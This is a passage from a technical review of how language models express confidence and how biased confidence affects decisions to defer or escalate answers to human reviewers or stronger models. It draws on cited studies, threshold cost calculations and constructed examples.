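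If the model assesses an answer after producing it, it might consider mainly how well that answer fits the question and neglect evidence for rival answers. However, the activations at the line break can also depend on the question, including any evidence it contains for a rival. The trivia questions in the main experiments contained no such evidence, so they cannot show how the model would weigh it.

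### Components that raise stated confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* traces high confidence ratings to particular parts of two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers took questions a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the right one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They measured how strongly the model favoured high ratings by comparing the logits for 70 to 99 with those for 0 to 30. They then selected cases where the right answer sharply reduced this preference and looked for the components responsible.

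Most of the effect came from a small set of components, largely in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, removing 3,000 of about 528,000 connections eliminated 75% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. Eight of the ten most important components were the same on all three sets of questions.

Weakening the top ten components improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best setting reduced ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. The improvement on MMLU was smaller, from 0.28 to 0.19 in Qwen and from 0.17 to 0.07 in Llama. The researchers did not report AUROC, so the gain may come only from lower ratings overall. Platt scaling, a standard correction fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, gave a lower ECE than weakening the components in all four comparisons.

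The components did not respond specifically to correctness. The researchers replaced wrong answers from Qwen with the right answer, a plausible wrong one or an unrelated phrase. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, they replaced "architect" with "politician", "priest" or "board game". The preference for high ratings fell by an average of 8.5 logits with the right answer, 7.7 with the plausible wrong one and 8.7 with the unrelated phrase. Confidence therefore depended on the answer in these cases, which limits how far Seo and colleagues' finding of answer-independence generalizes.

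The choice of cases partly explains this insensitivity to correctness. The researchers selected questions on which the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one, so other substitutes were likely to lower its confidence too. In a separate group of cases, the right answer raised confidence, and none of the ten most important components were the same. The model as a whole may therefore be more sensitive to correctness than the first set of components.

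Swapping the answer also cannot reveal positive evidence bias. When "priest" replaces "architect", the displayed answer has less support than before and its rival has more, so the balance-of-evidence rule and the chosen-evidence rule both predict lower confidence.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Training may improve stated confidence if it is a poor guide to correctness. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The prediction came from a linear readout of the activations rather than a number the model wrote. Accuracy meant the probability that the original model gave to the correct option.

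The researchers compared these predictions with accuracy and with a measure they call output consistency, which describes how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / log M.

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the probabilities p₁ to p_M, calculated as −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_M log p_M). Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

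Before training, models' stated percentages had almost no correlation (0.04) with accuracy on topics reserved for testing. After training, the activation readout had a correlation of 0.73. Part of this improvement may come from switching from stated percentages to activations.

The trained predictions followed accuracy closely only on questions similar to those used in training. In arithmetic, the training problems included easy additions and harder multiplications, and the test problems were easy multiplications. On the test problems, Qwen3.5 9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics absent from the training questions, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Predictions from models trained on arithmetic and tested on science or medicine also followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

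As a result, the ratings for confident mistakes were much too high. Qwen3.5 gave nearly all its probability to a wrong option on many medical questions, but the readout never predicted accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing. Yax and colleagues argue that a model has access only to its own beliefs, and that a false belief learned from training data may look the same internally as a true one. Similar errors occurred in the small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, where for four of one model's nine wrong answers, all three further samples gave the same answer.

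Training a model to state its confidence more accurately in words can cause other problems. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the planned method trained Gemma 3 4B only on questions it usually answered correctly. Nearly all the training examples therefore had high confidence, and the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Adding the questions it usually got wrong raised the AUROC to 0.774, but the model then reported almost nothing except 5% and 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

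Confidence that tracks output consistency accounts for rival answers, since with two options it depends only on the difference between their logits. But if the logits already contain a positive evidence bias, this confidence will be biased too, because it rises when probability concentrates on one answer, even if the bias caused that concentration.

### Could the commitment signal be a positive evidence bias?

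Kumaran's residuals are what a positive evidence bias in verbalized confidence could produce. Suppose that token-probability confidence follows the difference between the evidence for the chosen answer and the evidence for its rival, x − y. Verbalized confidence also responds to the total, as in the mixture described earlier:

a(x − y) + b(x + y).

If the total and the difference are unrelated across questions, removing the part that token probabilities predict leaves b(x + y). This residual cannot predict correctness if only the difference helps predict which answer is right. But it will predict abstention if the model is also more willing to answer when there is more total evidence. A model with this bias would be more willing to stand by its diagnosis for the patient with evidence of 7 for A and 5 for B than for the patient with 3 for A and 1 for B, although both diagnoses are equally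 likely to be right.

Many other causes would produce the same residuals, including familiar names, fluent wording and a tendency toward caution on certain topics. None of these studies varied the evidence for and against an answer separately, so their results don't show which cause is responsible. The commitment signal is a reason to look for the bias in verbalized confidence, but it isn't evidence that the bias exists.

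A researcher could test for this bias by giving a model many cases like those of the two patients and recording its token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it later abstains. If greater total evidence raises stated confidence and makes abstention rarer but leaves token probabilities unchanged, the bias enters after the model has chosen its answer. If token probabilities also rise, at least part of the bias enters earlier. If only abstention changes, the total evidence affects how readily the model answers but not its estimate of being right.

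## What biased confidence does to deferral and escalation

Organisations use a model's confidence mainly to decide which of its answers a person or a stronger model should check. Biased confidence can let wrong answers through. It can also send so many sound answers to reviewers that they have no time for the doubtful ones.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Accepting the answer costs (1 − p) × E on average, and sending it to a reviewer who is always right costs R. Deferral is therefore cheaper when

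(1 − p) × E > R, or p < 1 − R/E.

If an error counts as a loss of 5 and a review as a loss of 1, the confidence threshold for accepting an answer without review is 0.80. Accepting an answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected loss of 1.5, which is more than the loss from a review. With a 90% chance, the expected loss is 0.5, which is less.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that no other threshold does as well if confidence is calibrated. They also show that a constant bias has the same effect as moving the threshold. If a model adds 10 percentage points to every estimate, a threshold of 0.80 lets through answers with only a 70% chance of being right. Raising the threshold to 0.90 corrects this. A positive evidence bias is harder to correct because it inflates confidence more in some cases than in others.

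### When unlike cases share a score

In a hypothetical example, a model handles 1,000 cases and reports 90% confidence in every answer. In 500 clear cases, the evidence strongly favours one answer and the model is right 95% of the time. In the other 500, the conflicted cases, there is strong evidence on both sides and the model is right 70% of the time. Each error counts as a loss of 5, each review counts as a loss of 1, and reviewers make no mistakes.

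| Policy | Reviews | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0 | 175 | 875 |
| Review only the conflicted cases | 500 | 25 | 625 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Because 0.90 is above the 0.80 threshold, the organisation accepts every answer and pays 875. The model is right 82.5% of the time overall, so recalibration would lower the score to 0.825, which is still above the threshold, and the cost would stay at 875. A rescaling that took the score below 0.80 would send every answer to review, at a cost of 1,000. No rescaling can reduce the cost to 625, because both kinds of case have the same score and any rescaling would give them the same new score.

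A model that followed the chosen-evidence rule would report the same confidence when the evidence is 7 against 4 as when it is 7 against 6. On the scale used for the two patients, the favoured diagnosis is 95% likely in the first case and 73% likely in the second.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that recalibrating the score and applying the cost-based threshold is the best anyone can do with the score alone. The remaining loss comes from unlike cases that share a score. Its size depends partly on the grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probabilities among those cases. In the example, the true probabilities are 0.125 above and below their average, so the grouping loss is 0.125², or 0.0156. When average accuracy c is above the threshold t, separating the cases would save at least

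E × [grouping loss − (1 − c)(c − t)]

per case, if that figure is positive. Here it is 5 × (0.0156 − 0.175 × 0.025), or about 56 per thousand cases. The actual saving is 250, but the formula is useful because it needs only the variance. An organisation could use it to judge whether a better score is worth paying for.

*Beyond calibration* (2022) gives an extreme case in which a classifier is calibrated and as accurate as possible, yet its confidence is wrong for every individual input. The problem also occurs in language models. In one comparison in *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), ordinary calibration left a grouping loss of 1.14, and correcting confidence separately for each subgroup of questions removed it. Such a correction needs some feature that identifies the subgroups, so in the constructed example a person or system has to detect that the evidence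 conflicts.

### Leaving the decision to the model

Some systems let the model decide when to hand over a case. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers then added an option to abstain and told the model it was better to be safe. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence without the option to abstain, measured from token probabilities, had been about 77%.

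If each error costs 5 and each review costs 1, letting GPT-4o abstain would cost 1,236. That is less than the 1,815 for answering everything, but more than the 1,000 for reviewing every question. GPT-4o did not know these costs, and its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 69.1%, well below the 80% needed to justify accepting its answers without review.

The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B to test whether confidence causes abstention. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered strongly toward high confidence. Anything that inflates confidence, including a positive evidence bias, could therefore make a model hand over fewer cases. However, the steering pattern may partly represent a readiness to abstain, because the researchers built it from questions they had ranked by how far confidence in the best answer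 exceeded confidence in the option to abstain.

Models don't reliably follow instructions to abstain below a given confidence threshold. With an instructed threshold of 46%, GPT-4o still abstained about half the time when it was 80% confident. Gemma almost never abstained under the same instruction until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to reword the prompt. Having software compare the model's confidence with the threshold is safer, but this still requires a suitable measure of confidence. Verbalized confidence is a doubtful choice when it is better at predicting whether a model will stand by an answer than whether the answer is right.

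DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that eight models differed widely in when they escalated decisions that depended on predictions, such as whether a loan would be approved or a hotel booking cancelled. The researchers told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, and the model then chose whether to act on its own prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini usually acted once that accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano needed about 91%. When an error cost four times as much as escalation, Qwen3.5 9B made the cheaper choice 62% of the time. Stating the costs raised this to 64%, or to 79% with extended reasoning switched on.

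Fine-tuning the Qwen model on worked calculations raised the figure to essentially 100%, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. But when the researchers withheld the accuracy rate, the figure fell to about 84% because the model made up a rate. The training had taught it to apply the threshold rule but not to estimate its own chance of being right.

A model's estimate of its own accuracy can be about right on average but wrong for particular groups of cases. GPT-5-mini's escalation rates implied an average estimated accuracy of 80%, close to its actual 78%. But in individual groups of cases, the estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 points too high.

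### What a confidence cut-off achieves

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how much accuracy improves when a system withholds the least confident half of its answers. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered trivia questions, and confidence was the average log probability of the answer's tokens. The table shows the three models for which the paper gives both figures.

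| Model | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 58.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 80.1% |

Confidence was clearly useful, but the most accurate model gained the least from it. If the penalty is 5 for accepting a wrong answer and 1 for reviewing any answer, accepting the more confident half of the answers would carry a higher total penalty than reviewing them for the Llama base model, and about the same for Gemma.

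These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The original marking software often rejected right answers that appeared inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. An organisation that set its threshold with such software would underestimate its model's accuracy and send too many cases to review.

A threshold that works for one subject may not work for another. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), Cacioli collected stated confidence from 33 models on MMLU questions. The average AUROC was 0.750 on applied and professional subjects, 0.662 on natural science and 0.655 on formal reasoning. The overall AUROC ranged from 0.498 for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. But individual models' subject profiles were unstable, correlating at only about 0.16 between random halves of the questions, so a test on a few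 dozen errors would be a poor basis for setting a threshold for each subject.

### Missing information and missing answers

A model should also defer when it lacks the information to answer. Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave five models 500 medical examination questions, with and without warnings that the information might be incomplete. The strongest warning lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence only from 90.9% to 89.5% and GPT-5's from 80.9% to 79.8%. However, the researchers did not remove anything from the questions, so a model that could see that a question was complete had little reason to become less confident. The small drops are therefore limited evidence of overconfidence.

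A harder test replaced the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models chose it between 15.6% and 38.2% of the time. Llama 3 8B chose it least often, and its stated confidence averaged 97% while its token-probability confidence averaged 28%. The wording may have lowered the rate for some models, since the questions still contained enough information and only the right option was missing. "None of the above" would have been a fairer option.

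GPT-5 chose the option to decline less often than GPT-4o did (19.2% against 38.2%), but its average confidence was much lower (69% against 86%). Across all 500 questions, 18.6% of GPT-5's responses and 42.8% of GPT-4o's were wrong with high confidence, defined as above 80%. Sending every answer at or below 80% confidence to review would therefore have caught about 77% of GPT-5's wrong answers but only 31% of GPT-4o's. A model that is bad at declining to answer can still report confidence that helps software decide which answers to escalate.

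Some systems can decide when to escalate without relying on confidence. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) describes a design for clinical risk scores in which a language model reads a patient's notes and marks each finding as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculates the range of possible scores and prompts the clinician only about unknowns that could change the decision. This design suits tasks with a fixed scoring formula, which most diagnoses lack.

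### When objections flood the queue

A model that overreacts to contrary evidence causes the opposite problem. In a second constructed example, a model answers 1,000 two-option questions with 95% accuracy and reports 95% confidence. A second model answers the same questions with 70% accuracy, and the two models' errors are independent. They disagree on 320 questions, and the first model is right on 285 of these, or 89%. That is above the 0.80 threshold, so the organisation should accept the first model's answers even when the second model disagrees. The first model's 50 errors then cost 250.

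In the advice experiments, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. An overreaction that large would lower the first model's confidence from 95% to just under 80%, and all 320 disputed answers would go to review. The total cost would be 395, including the cost of 15 errors that both models make. If the first model instead switched to the second model's answer whenever they disagreed, it would correct 35 wrong answers but replace 285 right ones with wrong ones, and the total cost would rise to 1,500.

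Reviewers also have limited time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best threshold depends on how many cases are already waiting. Suppose each waiting case costs h per round, and reviewers finish one case per round with probability μ. Once new cases stop arriving, clearing a queue of b cases costs h × b(b + 1)/(2μ), so one more case adds h(b + 1)/μ. If h is 0.05, μ is 0.5 and nine cases are waiting, the extra delay costs 1. This brings the total cost of a review to 2 and lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60. A case with a 70% chance of being right would therefore go to review if the queue were empty, but not if nine cases were waiting. Needless objections can thus keep reviewers from seeing the conflicted cases that most need review.

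When reviewers can check only some of the answers, the riskiest ones may not be the best to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 144 answers from a set of 720, half of which were wrong. The first ranked answers by risk alone, and the second also considered how severe an error would be and how easily a reviewer could correct it. Both selected nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the available evidence could correct about 102 of those the second selected, compared with 43 for the first. The second method also left more of the severe errors unreviewed. The researchers planted the errors and decided which kinds counted as correctable, so the benefit may differ with real reviewers.

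### Escalating to another model

In a model cascade, a cheap model answers first and a more expensive one takes over when confidence is low. Escalation improves accuracy only when the first model is wrong and the next one is right. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

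Simulated confidence scores suggest why adding a third model may not help. When the scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. The benefit disappeared when the scores had the same AUROC but also reflected how hard the question was for every model, because later models also got many of the escalated questions wrong. Conflicting evidence could have a similar effect if it misleads both the current model and the next one.

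Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, used disagreement among repeated samples from a small model to decide when to call a large one. On grade-school mathematics problems, this method was up to nine points more accurate than escalating the same number of questions at random. But on synthetic arithmetic, a rule based only on the number of digits and operations worked equally well. Sampling can also cost more than it saves. A system that draws k samples for every question and escalates a share r of them is cheaper than always calling the large model only if a large-model answer costs more than k/(1 − r) times as much as a small-model one. With ten samples and 30% escalation, the large-model answer must cost more than 14.3 times as much.

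AI agents can also hand over a task before finishing it. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior model estimates while it is writing whether it will succeed, and a stronger model takes over if success looks unlikely. This avoids finishing an attempt that will probably fail, but if writing out reasons raises a model's confidence, the handover may come too late. *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates business agents together with the human review that follows. It distinguishes correctly concluding that a case is indeterminate from deciding to send a finished result to a person. A model can be rightly confident that the evidence does not settle a question, so it should have a way to report this other than low confidence.

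### What each remedy repairs

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| A separate score for conflict | Clear and conflicted cases share a confidence level | Checking each claim against each document |
| Asking for confidence without authorship | Confidence rises because the answer appears to be the model's own | A separate prompt |
| Dividing by the total confidence in all candidate answers | Confidence ignores rival answers | Listing the rivals and rating each one |
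| An independent second answer | The first model makes mistakes that the second does not | Running a second model |
| Random audits | Nobody checks confident answers | Reviewers' time |

A separate score for conflict is the most direct remedy in the first constructed example. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) breaks a response into claims and labels whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. In a test on 2,293 examples, it found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in about 2% of the other cases. At those error rates, reviewing the flagged cases in the constructed example would cost about 660 instead of 875, before the cost of the checks. The method counts documents without weighing them, so three copies of one unreliable report count as three sources. Telling models to give a balanced answer did little. With the most strongly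 worded instruction, the share of claims with conflicting evidence fell from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4-mini and rose from 54% to 56% for Qwen3 32B.

Asking for confidence without attributing the answer to the model takes little extra work, but it may lower confidence in clear and conflicted cases alike. If it lowered every rating in the example from 0.90 to 0.75, all 1,000 cases would go to review. It would help only if confidence fell more in the conflicted cases than in the clear ones.

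Normalizing over rival answers could separate clear cases from conflicted ones. Suppose the model gives its chosen answer 0.90 in both, but gives the rival 0.10 in clear cases and 0.60 in conflicted ones. Dividing 0.90 by the total leaves confidence at 0.90 in the clear cases and lowers it to 0.60 in the conflicted ones, so only the conflicted cases go to review. Normalizing is therefore a promising remedy for a positive evidence bias, as long as the model lists the true rival and rates it fairly.

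A second answer is most informative if the second model has not seen the first one's answer, although comparing the two cannot reveal a mistake that both models make. *EDA* (2026), a system for assessing depression, compares a prediction from a person's words with one from their behaviour. If they disagree, a reviewer re-examines the transcript without seeing the behavioural result. The system accepts the reviewer's label only if the reviewer cites the transcript and reports confidence above 0.8, and otherwise uses the behavioural prediction. Confidence therefore affects the final decision but not which cases are reviewed.

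Random audits can find mistakes that every other signal misses. As Saketos and colleagues point out, a system that learns only from deferred cases gets no feedback on whether the answers it accepted were right. In the first constructed example, auditing 100 random answers would cost 100 and prevent errors worth 87.5, for a net cost of 12.5. The auditors would expect to find 17 or 18 errors, compared with the 10 implied by 90% confidence. If they also recorded whether the evidence conflicted, they would expect about 15 of the errors among the 50 or so conflicted cases and only two or three among the clear ones, which would show them that the confidence score was failing to account for conflicting evidence.

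### The human reviewer

Human reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer is wrong with probability e, a review has an expected cost of R + e × E, and the threshold becomes 1 − R/E − e. With an error cost of 5, a review cost of 1 and a 10% reviewer error rate, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Reviewing the 500 conflicted cases in the first constructed example would then save nothing, because 50 reviewer errors would bring the total cost back to 875. Reviewers would make that many errors if they accepted just a third of the model's 150 wrong answers in those cases and made no other mistakes.

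That level of deference is plausible. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films. Participants could always decline to answer, and the researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, people said they did not know 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the second experiment that used payments, the figures were 32% and 2% among participants who were not offered any.

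The advice also made people more confident and less accurate. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence among people with no money at stake rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when AI was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one helped only a little. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, people with money at stake said they did not know 39% of the time without AI and 7% with it.

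Professional reviewers working on their own subject may resist bad advice better than people answering film trivia. The experiments' advice was also wrong far more often than most models are, so the fall in accuracy is weak evidence about AI advice in general. But reviewers mostly see the cases where a model is least reliable, and a wrong answer shown beside the case could discourage them from admitting doubt. An organisation could have reviewers record their own answer, or that they do not know, before they see the model's. The experiments did not test that order, so an organisation that adopts it should check whether its reviewers catch more of the model's errors.
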